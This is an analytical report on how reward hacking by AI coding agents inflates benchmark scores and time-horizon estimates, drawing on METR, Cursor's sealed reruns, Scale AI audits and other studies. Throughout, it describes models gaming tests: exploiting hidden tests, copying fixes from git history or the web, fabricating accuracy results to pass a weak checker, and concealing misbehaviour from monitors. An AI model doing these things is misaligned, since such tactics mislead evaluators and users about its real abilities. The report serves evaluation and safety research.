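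If models cheat more on hard tasks, as METR's observations suggest, the honest score will usually lie between the score that counts cheated tasks as failures and the score that leaves them out. An evaluator can narrow this range by comparing cheated tasks with others of similar difficulty, as in this example. Measuring g directly requires a sealed rerun, which the coding company Cursor has carried out.

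### How METR turns passes into a time horizon

On an ordinary benchmark, one false pass in 100 attempts raises the score by at most one percentage point. It can change a time horizon much more, because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results, and a false pass can change the curve's slope.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. Each task has a length t, usually the geometric mean of the times that skilled people took to complete it. METR converts every attempt by a model into a pass or a failure, even on tasks with a continuous score, by setting a threshold based on human performance. It then fits this curve for each model:

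probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure sets h and β to the values that best match the results. When a task's length t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On the curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles.

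Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The odds fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length, so each doubling halves them. They are 2 to 1 at two hours and even at four hours, so the model's 50% time horizon is four hours. This slope is fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones, and here the 80% horizon is one hour, four times shorter.

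Now suppose the model gets an unearned pass on half of the 16-hour attempts it would otherwise fail. Its success rate on 16-hour tasks rises from 20% to 60%, and its odds become 1.5 to 1. The odds now fall only from 4 to 1.5 over the same four doublings, so the curve is much flatter and doesn't reach even odds until about 50 hours. The model's time horizon is now more than 12 times as long, although its abilities haven't improved.

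The effect also accelerates. With success at one hour held at 80%, the fitted horizon changes like this:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Fitted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours |
| 40% | 8.5 hours |
| 60% | 50 hours |
| 70% | 1,250 hours |

Raising the success rate at 16 hours from 20% to 40% roughly doubles the horizon, and raising it from 40% to 60% multiplies the horizon by six. At 80% the curve would be flat and there would be no horizon. Once the rate passes 50%, the fitted horizon is longer than any task in the example, so it depends entirely on extrapolating beyond the data.

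Cheating raises the horizon less when it is spread evenly across task lengths. If f is 10% on both the one-hour and the 16-hour tasks, the horizon rises from 4 hours to about 5.5. The effect depends on how many long tasks have unearned passes, and there are several reasons to worry about the long tasks in METR's suite.

One reason is that the suite has few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, it more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. (It also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.) According to The Decoder, just five tasks take 16 hours or longer. Six runs of each give 30 attempts, so a handful of false passes can change the success rate considerably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

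The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In a post for METR on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors acknowledges that people were never timed on most of the longer tasks, so their lengths are estimates.

Cheating can also be concentrated in long tasks. RE-Bench contributed seven tasks to the original suite, all of which METR rates at eight hours. o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on these tasks, far more often than on HCAST, whose tasks are mostly shorter. If METR had not caught those runs, they would have gone into the data at the eight-hour point on the curve, where they could distort the score a lot.

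To find cheated passes, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the flagged runs before METR computes a time horizon.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, errors at one end can distort the other. According to the post for METR, improving a model's results on tasks it rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon. False passes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve may predict less success on short tasks than the model achieves. So a model that cheats on the longest tasks could appear to have a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% horizon than it really has.

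A different statistical model would make the estimate less volatile. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline, which comes from a METR research note, gives every AI the same slope, and they find that it predicts held-out results better than separate slopes on nearly every measure. In the example above, suppose the other AI models set the shared slope so that the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The model with 80% success at one hour and 60% at 16 hours then gets a horizon of 14 hours instead of 50. That is still more than three times too long, and the curve no longer fits the model's results well, but the model's false passes can't flatten its own curve.

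Unnoticed cheating could also distort the trend in horizons over time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. They are more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because if the tasks happen to be unusually easy, they are easy for every model and the error largely cancels out. Errors from cheating don't cancel out when some models cheat much more than others. If newer models cheated more and evaluators missed it, the trend would look steeper than it is.

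### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same kind of harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

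METR calculated the time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, that much growth would take more than two and a half years. The same runs by the same model therefore support very different views of how advanced it is, depending on a decision someone makes after the runs are over.

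The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about how to treat cheating. Kwa and colleagues compute them by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from the data and measuring how much the results vary. This captures the effect of which tasks happened to be in the suite and how the runs turned out, but not the effect of how cheating is treated, because every sample treats it the same way. So the interval of 5 to 40 hours is the uncertainty that remains after counting every detected cheat as a failure.

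The 71 hours obtained by discarding the cheating attempts may seem oddly high compared with the two-point example. There, a model with 20% genuine passes, 40% cheated passes and 40% failures on 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 4 hours if cheats count as failures, about 6 hours if they are discarded and 50 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives a result close to the lowest figure because many honest attempts remain at 16 hours, and most of them are failures.

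For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding cheated attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The curve then depends on shorter tasks, and if the model passes most of those, almost any long horizon is consistent with the data. The interval therefore stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. That number is not a serious possibility for what the model can do, because the remaining tasks put hardly any upper limit on the estimate.

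The figure of over 270 hours has a similar weakness, because the longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that even when no model cheats, there is no reason to assume that length and difficulty are related in the same way for tasks longer than those in the suite.

The choice also changes GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had estimated at 16 hours or more. At 71 or 270 hours, it would be well ahead of both.

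METR did not endorse any of the three numbers as "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Journalists and people making comparison charts may choose 11.3 hours because it comes from METR's standard method, but it could be wrong in either direction. It is too low if the model could have honestly done some of the tasks it cheated on, while any cheating that METR's reviewers missed would push it up. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced different numbers from the same model.

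METR still had to assess how dangerous the model was, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and therefore judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

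The other benchmarks may also contain unearned passes, but that doesn't seriously weaken this evidence. METR was asking whether the model might be much more capable than its rivals, and unearned passes make a model look better than it is. If even inflated scores were unremarkable, the honest ones would be too. The objection is stronger if OpenAI had already counted detected cheating as failure, because the scores could then be too low. The argument from the trend is weaker, since a trend shows what is typical, and new models are tested partly to find out whether they are exceptions.

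METR also considered what the model tends to do, but it concentrated on capability, which it regards as the more important limit on catastrophic loss-of-control risk from current models. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and shared incidents from internal use. METR saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured by how openly this happened and by OpenAI catching and reporting it. If OpenAI's monitoring can detect this behaviour, it would probably detect more worrying behaviour too.

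METR adds that it would not necessarily be reassured by a later model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a low rate of detected cheating brings the three estimates close together, but this is reassuring only if the monitor and the reviewers are catching most of the cheating.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review, but also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

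The difficulty has persisted with later models. METR's broader update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), has a full title that includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities.

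## How far scores fall when the shortcuts are closed

Cursor sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer, to work in it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the company counted how many of one model's passes on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the fix, and that it reran the benchmark with the fixes out of reach. The count gives the share of passes that were unearned, and the rerun shows how much the original score overstated what the same model could do.

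### Cursor's sealed rerun

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, all from projects whose real fixes are already online. Cursor had an auditing model review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 running at its "max" effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus 4.8 had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's git history. In 63% of the attempts that passed, it had retrieved the fix.

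Sometimes the test environment gave the model a reason to look for an existing solution. One task, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for handling data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem, so it started searching for the solution.

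Cursor then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the project's git history with a single commit, and it restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries from which the agent can install software the project needs.

In the stricter harness, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

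### Most of the retrieved passes came back

Opus 4.8 used a retrieved fix in 63% of its passes, which account for about 55 of its 87 points. If it had needed the retrieved fix in every one of those passes, its sealed score would have been about 32%. It lost only 14 points, so it still earned roughly three quarters of those 55 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes.

The 14-point drop is a net figure, because Jain doesn't compare the two runs task by task. Opus 4.8 may have lost more than 14 points from passes that relied on retrieval and regained some by passing tasks it had failed before.

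We can also use this result to check the three ways of scoring a caught cheat. Counting the retrieved passes as failures gives 32%, counting them as successes gives 87%, and discarding them gives 71%, which is within two points of the sealed score. We would expect this pattern from a model that cheats at random, so Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up fixes largely out of habit.

Some cheating follows a different pattern. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them tried to recover it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. If cheating had let them pass those problems, they would be much less likely to pass them again once the shortcut was closed. But Gui chose difficult tasks, while Opus 4.8 could do most of SWE-Bench Pro without help.

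### What else could have moved the score

If each score comes from one attempt at each of the 731 tasks, the margin of error on the loss is about four points. The true loss is then probably between 10 and 18 points, and the share that came back is probably between two thirds and four fifths.

The seal may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation and discussions of similar bugs. If some of the 14 points came from honest passes that relied on this material, cheating overstated the score by less than 14 points.

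Other problems may have the opposite effect, leaving scores too high even after the shortcuts are blocked. Jain calls the network block a "best-effort" control. Package registries can also leak answers, and CAISI has caught models using package managers to install newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Sealing the environment also can't remove what a model remembers from training, so some of the passes that came back may have relied on memory.

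According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. In many of them, the hidden tests require details that the task description never mentions. A model that writes its own working fix may therefore fail, while copying the official fix would get those details right. Part of Opus 4.8's loss could reflect these unfair tests. For another 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests were too weak, so the sealed score can still include unearned passes.

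Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping, so an evaluator using different prompts could find a larger or smaller gap with the same models.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in these results, because it recommends benchmarks built from private code and offers its own, CursorBench, as an example. However, the largest fall it reports on SWE-Bench Pro is for its own model, Composer, and it no longer treats Composer's standard score there as reliable. It would be unlikely to publish this if it were trying to make its product look good.

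### Why Opus 4.6 barely moved

Opus 4.6 sometimes cheated, even though its score held up when the shortcuts were closed. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed runs on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Datacurve classed more than 12% of the runs it reviewed as cheated. According to an account of a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026), Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from git history 25% of the time, Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time, and GPT models never did.

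If Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in Cursor's tests, it must have been able to solve nearly all the tasks it cheated on. Or it may have cheated less in Cursor's harness. Jain doesn't report how many fixes Opus 4.6 retrieved, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also ran SWE-Bench Pro with the git history hidden and GitHub blocked. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. This fits Cursor's finding that the model lost almost nothing, but it is weak support because CAIS and Anthropic used different agent software, which can change a score more than blocking the shortcuts does. With the shortcuts blocked in both cases, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% using a basic command-line agent and 50.7% using OpenAI's agent, Codex. To measure overstatement, an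 evaluator has to compare scores with and without the shortcuts while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

### How much of the apparent progress survives

Cursor also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, with many models at several effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into a task. These are some of the results:

| Model and effort setting | Standard score | Sealed score | Fall in points |
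|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the standard score at max effort rose by almost 15 points but the sealed score rose by only six, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared when Cursor closed the shortcuts. The remaining six points are a real improvement, so the word "swamping" in Jain's title is fair for this pair of models only if it means that most of the gain was false.

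Extra effort also looks less useful in the sealed runs. Going from high to max effort added eight points to Opus 4.8's standard score but fewer than three to its sealed score. Some of the gain in the standard runs may come from the model having more time to find answers online.

Preventing models from looking up the fix also changed their ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth by standard score to last by sealed score, while Opus 4.6 at max effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. A customer choosing between those two by standard score would have picked the one with the lower sealed score.

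On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer lost more points than Opus 4.8 because it had more failures that shortcuts could turn into passes, as the formula S = c + (1 − c)f predicts. In the sealed run, Composer failed 46% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 27%. Composer's extra 20.7 points in the standard run are equivalent to passing 45% of the tasks it would otherwise have failed. For Opus 4.8, the figure is 52%, so Composer's larger drop doesn't mean that shortcuts worked for it more often.

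### A second comparison, using prompts

Kouremetis provides similar figures for hacking tests, although the shortcuts there were forbidden rather than closed. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, for 506 model-puzzle pairs. The models had web access in every condition. In one condition, the prompt did not mention cheating. In the strictest, it listed the forbidden shortcuts and warned that using any of them would mean automatic failure.

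Without the warning, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes involved cheating. With it, they passed 185 times, and 11 involved cheating. Passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174. The pass rate fell from 41.5% to 36.6%, or to 34.4% if the remaining cheated passes count as failures. That is a drop of about five to seven percentage points, although cheated passes had made up 15 points of the original rate.

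The two comparisons look like this side by side:

| | Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | 22 models on Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Unearned share | 63% | 37% |
| Cheated passes counted as failures | 32% | 26% |
| Cheated passes discarded | 71% | 31% |
| Shortcuts closed or forbidden | 73.0% | 34% to 37% |

In both cases, counting cheated passes as failures would have understated what the models could do. Kouremetis reports that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times, but that figure is all passes divided by clean passes, which is right only if the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. The five-fold figure is for GPT-5.4, which had ten passes, only two of them clean. Under the strict warning, it passed eight puzzles, seven of them cleanly. Claude Sonnet 5 had nine passes, three of them clean, so the same calculation gives a three-fold inflation.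 Under the strict warning it had ten clean passes, so its original score was not too high.

Results for single models are less reliable than the totals across all 22, though, because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition. Kouremetis estimates that chance alone can change a model's total by about four puzzles. Opus 4.8 fell from 19 passes to 14 under the strict warning, but under a milder one it passed 20 puzzles without cheating.

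Warning models in a prompt is also a weaker control than sealing the environment. Some models ignored the warning, and others may have avoided legitimate searches to reduce the risk of failing. The experiment still supports Cursor's main finding, on a different kind of task and with many more models.

### Cheating across model generations

Neither study covers the most recent models, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers work at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, and audited 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark.

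A program first searched each transcript for signs of a shortcut, such as commands that read later git history. A judging model then decided whether the pass was legitimate, a second judge tried to overturn that decision, and a third settled disagreements. In all 31 cases where two human reviewers agreed on a verdict, the judges reached the same one. Luo and colleagues call an unearned pass a "violation" only if the transcript shows a definite shortcut, an intention to use it and an effect on the grade. They put unearned passes that resulted from weak tests or careless work in a separate category.

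On SWE-Bench Pro, they compared Anthropic's models on 49 tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 had passed, and OpenAI's models on 104 tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 of 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 of 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 49 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 of 104 | 2 | 2% |
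| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 of 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 of 104 | 0 | 0% |

The rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than it looks, because Opus 4.7 had more chances to record a violation. It made three attempts at each task while Fable 5 made one, and a task counted as a violation if even one attempt passed by cheating.

Violations nearly disappeared in the newest model tested from each company, but the effect on the number of passes differed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the 49 tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. Fable 5.1 failed a third of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated and passed the rest, almost always without cheating.

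GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although 71 violations had vanished. Even if all eight were tasks on which Sol had cheated, Astra passed the other 63 without a violation. (Four of its 96 passes were unearned for other reasons.)

These comparisons don't measure overstatement, because a later model such as Astra may have passed tasks that Sol could not have done honestly. GPT-5.1 Codex, an older OpenAI model, provides better evidence about Sol. It had already passed 70 of the 71 tasks where Sol cheated, without a violation. Up to 29 of those passes were unearned for other reasons, but at least 41 were legitimate, and Sol could probably have done many of those tasks too.

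Two models passed all 104 tasks in the OpenAI sample, which is very unlikely on this benchmark unless someone chose tasks that both models had already passed. A later model can only match that perfect score or fall below it, so some of Astra's eight lost passes may be due to chance.

Ordinary variation in scores can easily look like the effect of less cheating. Astra passed ten fewer tasks than Sol among the Terminal-Bench tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, but Sol had cheated on only four of those ten, and Astra failed the other six for some other reason.

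A leaderboard that showed only scores would mislead readers about the Anthropic models. On the full sample of 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Fable 5 passed 52 and the newer Fable 5.1 passed 36, a drop of 23 percentage points. But passes without a violation rose from 13 to 32.

SWE-Bench Pro is also an extreme case, since the unearned share of a score is high only when models can get at the answer. On MCP Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%, and Fable 5 had no violations on the 295 tasks compared.

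### When honest work cannot replace the shortcut

With the shortcut closed, Opus 4.8 still passed most of the tasks it had previously passed by retrieving the fix, because it could already fix most of the bugs. On a harder task, closing the shortcut can remove nearly all the passes.

In one task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, the agent receives three-dimensional models of an industrial robot's parts and has to write a file describing how they fit together and move. Luo and colleagues report that three AI models each passed by finding a description of the robot online. Because the AI models found it in different places, Luo and colleagues blocked all network access instead of individual sites.

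Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 wrote its own program to read the part files, worked out the position of each joint from the shapes, and tested its results against features it had set aside. The task was still possible, but the original passes gave almost no evidence that a model could do it reliably.

The pass mark makes the loss look more complete than it was. In its best attempt, one of the models that failed got all 12 of the robot's rigid parts right, but it failed because of errors in the details of the joints. A score with partial credit would have fallen much less.

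Shao and colleagues found a large drop in scores on FrontierScience, whose research questions often have solutions in published papers. About two thirds of the passing attempts they audited had copied from the source paper, which is close to Opus 4.8's unearned share on SWE-Bench Pro. Attempts that closely followed the source averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403, so access to the answer seems to account for more than half the score. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if the models had found sources more often for easier questions, but Shao and colleagues say it used the same tasks with and without the source.

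Some of their other cases show even larger falls, but not necessarily because the model couldn't do the task. In one, an empty submission received full marks because of a scoring fault, and a corrected grader gave it zero. The model didn't attempt the task again, so the new score shows that the pass was unearned but not whether the model could have earned it.

### Does overstatement grow with capability?

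Cursor's results suggest that cheating inflates scores more for newer Anthropic models. At max effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, the overstatement rose from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The violation rates from Scale AI also rose steeply over several generations of both companies' models. In an experiment described by CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more.

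AISI, however, found no clear relation between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and neither did Kouremetis across the 22 models on Cybench. OpenAI's models didn't follow the pattern in Cursor's data either, since GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting.

The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. AISI's rates include failed attempts to cheat and cover models from several developers. A more capable model could try to cheat just as often but succeed more, which would raise its score without changing AISI's figure. Luo and colleagues count only attempts that pass. Impossible tasks measure how readily a model cheats when it has no honest way to pass, which is little evidence of how it behaves on tasks it can do. Only Cursor's figures measure how far the score falls.

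A more capable model is probably better at finding and using shortcuts, but it also fails fewer tasks, so cheating has less room to inflate its score. Opus 4.8 scored 82% on SWE-bench Multilingual with the shortcuts closed, so cheating could have added at most 18 points. Its score was nine points higher with the shortcuts open.

The newest results are evidence against a steady rise in violations. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had far fewer violations on SWE-Bench Pro than the earlier Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decrease was due to less copying of fixes from git history or other protected material. Across all five benchmarks, these cases fell from 33 to 7 for Anthropic's models and from 84 to 1 for OpenAI's.

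Luo and colleagues don't attribute the change to better training, because they kept each model's original test conditions and didn't ensure that all models had the same access to git history and the internet. If Astra had no access to later changes, its lack of violations would show little about whether it was inclined to use them. But Gray Swan and OpenAI found low cheating rates for Astra models on other tests, which makes a real change in behaviour more likely.

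AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. The fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, successive versions from the same company, fits this view. If AISI is right, overstatement could rise or fall with each release, and an estimate from one model can't be applied to the next. Cursor's published reruns stop at Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so they don't measure how much overstatement remains in the scores of newer models.

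## Why the overstatement grows when success is hard to verify

Cursor could rerun SWE-Bench Pro with many models because a program checks whether each patch passes. For many other tasks, checking whether an attempt succeeded is slow or expensive, and unearned passes are harder to prevent and catch.

### What makes success hard to check

How hard a task is to verify depends on how many resources a check takes, how many of the task's requirements it covers, how much expertise it requires, and how long a failure takes to show.

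A test suite costs almost nothing to run, so an evaluator can use it on every attempt by every model. Human review costs the same amount for each additional attempt. If checking a program takes nearly as long as writing it, few people will check it thoroughly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents already write more code than developers can meaningfully review, which leaves the tests as the only check.

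A check that is easy to run can still miss a lot. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 test programs in a respected suite, but that suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. A compiler also has to reject invalid programs, and this one accepted a function call with too many arguments and a variable defined twice.

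Expertise matters for judging success because many requirements are unwritten. A competent programmer from outside a large software project may not notice that a patch doesn't fit the project's conventions, but the maintainers can tell.

Delay is the only part of the verification problem that more money can't fix. Badly organised code may pass every test today but cause trouble a year later, when someone tries to extend it. Research ideas are an extreme case. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter.

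### Hard to do and hard to check

A task can be very hard to do and still be easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research institute Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the model, so a table of memorised outputs would fail.

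Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. It is hard to see how the model could have faked this, though it may have memorized some of the original code in training.

Other tasks are easy to do but hard to check. Any agent can open every file in a folder, but we saw that agents often skip some, and a reader who has only the final report can't tell.

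The two kinds of difficulty affect different parts of the overstatement, (1 − c)f. Tasks that are hard to do lower c, the share a model can genuinely solve. Tasks that are hard to check raise f, the chance of an unearned pass on the rest. Here is the overstatement for some invented values:

| | Easy to check (f = 2%) | Hard to check (f = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do (c = 90%) | 0.2 points | 4 points |
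| Hard to do (c = 10%) | 1.8 points | 36 points |

Neither kind of difficulty does much damage alone, but together they can make a score almost meaningless.

Four effects increase the overstatement. When a task is hard to check, weak verifiers accept more bad work, and auditors struggle to tell a hack from a clever solution. The other two effects come from tasks being hard to do, which leaves fewer genuine passes to outnumber the false ones and makes honest work take more effort than a shortcut.

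### Weak verifiers accept more bad work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to prepare data, train a model on it and report the model's accuracy. The submission checker confirms that the report contains the right kinds of numbers and that a model file exists. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and worked out that the checker never loads the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file, which passed every automated check. Only Thaman's separate grader, which recomputes the results on hidden data, detected the fabrication.

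Recomputing the results was practical because the task was small. If training the model had taken a month on expensive hardware, an evaluator would have been tempted to trust the report.

Weak verifiers are common even on tasks that programs can check. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited five benchmarks of command-line tasks and found that many tasks had verifiers that could be exploited, some in several distinct ways. The attacks worked even without access to the verifier's code.

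A verifier can also work as designed but use too loose a definition of a correct answer. In inductive logic programming, a model has to find a general rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A list of the positive examples would meet both conditions without stating a rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models exploit loose definitions like this on reasoning tasks, and describes the behavior as subtler than tampering with test files.

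The longer an agent works against a weak verifier, the more chances it has to find something the verifier wrongly accepts. In an earlier version of their work, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations inside AI models. The agents could measure a kernel's speed in isolation, while a hidden evaluation measured how fast a complete model trained with it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Some of the gains measured in isolation were probably real, though, because a faster kernel may not speed up a full training run if the bottleneck is somewhere else.

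### Hard tasks leave fewer genuine passes

As the formula showed, the same f makes up a larger share of the score when c is low. On the hardest tasks, discarding the cheating attempts may leave no honest ones to judge by, as METR (2026) found for GPT-5.6 Sol on several long tasks.

### Honest work becomes costlier than a shortcut

In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log and list the records that meet certain conditions. Doing this properly takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 took two steps, because it found a file of precomputed answers left over from the grader and copied them. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

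Cheating is more attractive when the honest route is long or beyond the model's ability. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. Harder levels allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, for example, or added disks to the tower. At every level, the model could cheat by finding a hidden file with the solution or exploiting a planted bug. For most of the five models and three puzzles, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty.

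The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of making honest work harder, because the same shortcuts were available throughout. For two of the puzzles, another possible explanation is that harder versions take more moves and so give a model more time to come across the hidden file. That explanation doesn't fit Wordle, where the harder versions allow fewer guesses. Each rate comes from only ten games, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

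*BAITBENCH* (2026) found something similar in machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Models acting as judges classed the final solution as a hack in 57% of verdicts, but less often when the dataset was larger. The paper attributes this to more data making a legitimate pattern easier to learn. Thaman reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution.

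All of this evidence is about tasks that are harder to do, not harder to check. In Roth and colleagues' puzzles, software automatically detects every use of a planted shortcut, however hard the puzzle is. None of these experiments shows that models cheat more because nobody can check their work.

### Auditors can't always recognise a hack

When success is easy to check, an auditor can test whether a suspicious solution works, but otherwise the auditor may have to judge from the transcript whether the approach was legitimate. As we saw with GSO, storing results is either an ordinary optimisation or a hack, depending on how real users behave.

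*BAITBENCH* had to decide what counted as hacking in a task whose data contained no pattern to learn. Agents frequently read the correct answers for the test set and used them to choose between candidate models. It told the judges not to count this as hacking if the submitted solution didn't benefit from the leak and did no better than chance on held-out data. The judges classed 16% of solutions to this task as hacks, compared with 83% on the task with the highest rate. A stricter definition would have given a higher figure for the same behaviour.

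Badly specified tasks make it even harder to tell cheating from legitimate solutions. *EvilGenie* includes nine coding problems on which the grader rejects some valid answers or contradicts the instructions. On some of them, copying the expected outputs is practically the only way to pass. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the 145 clear ones. The paper's reviewers often found that what counted as a hack on the unclear problems was debatable. When they disagreed with a judging model, the model's verdict was usually defensible.

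Some hacks are hard to spot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) had people rate hacks by the time and knowledge needed to identify them, with one option for hacks that can't be detected without information from outside the transcript. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks in that collection. If a monitor with that detection rate and no false alarms flagged 19% of passes as unearned, the true share would be 30%.

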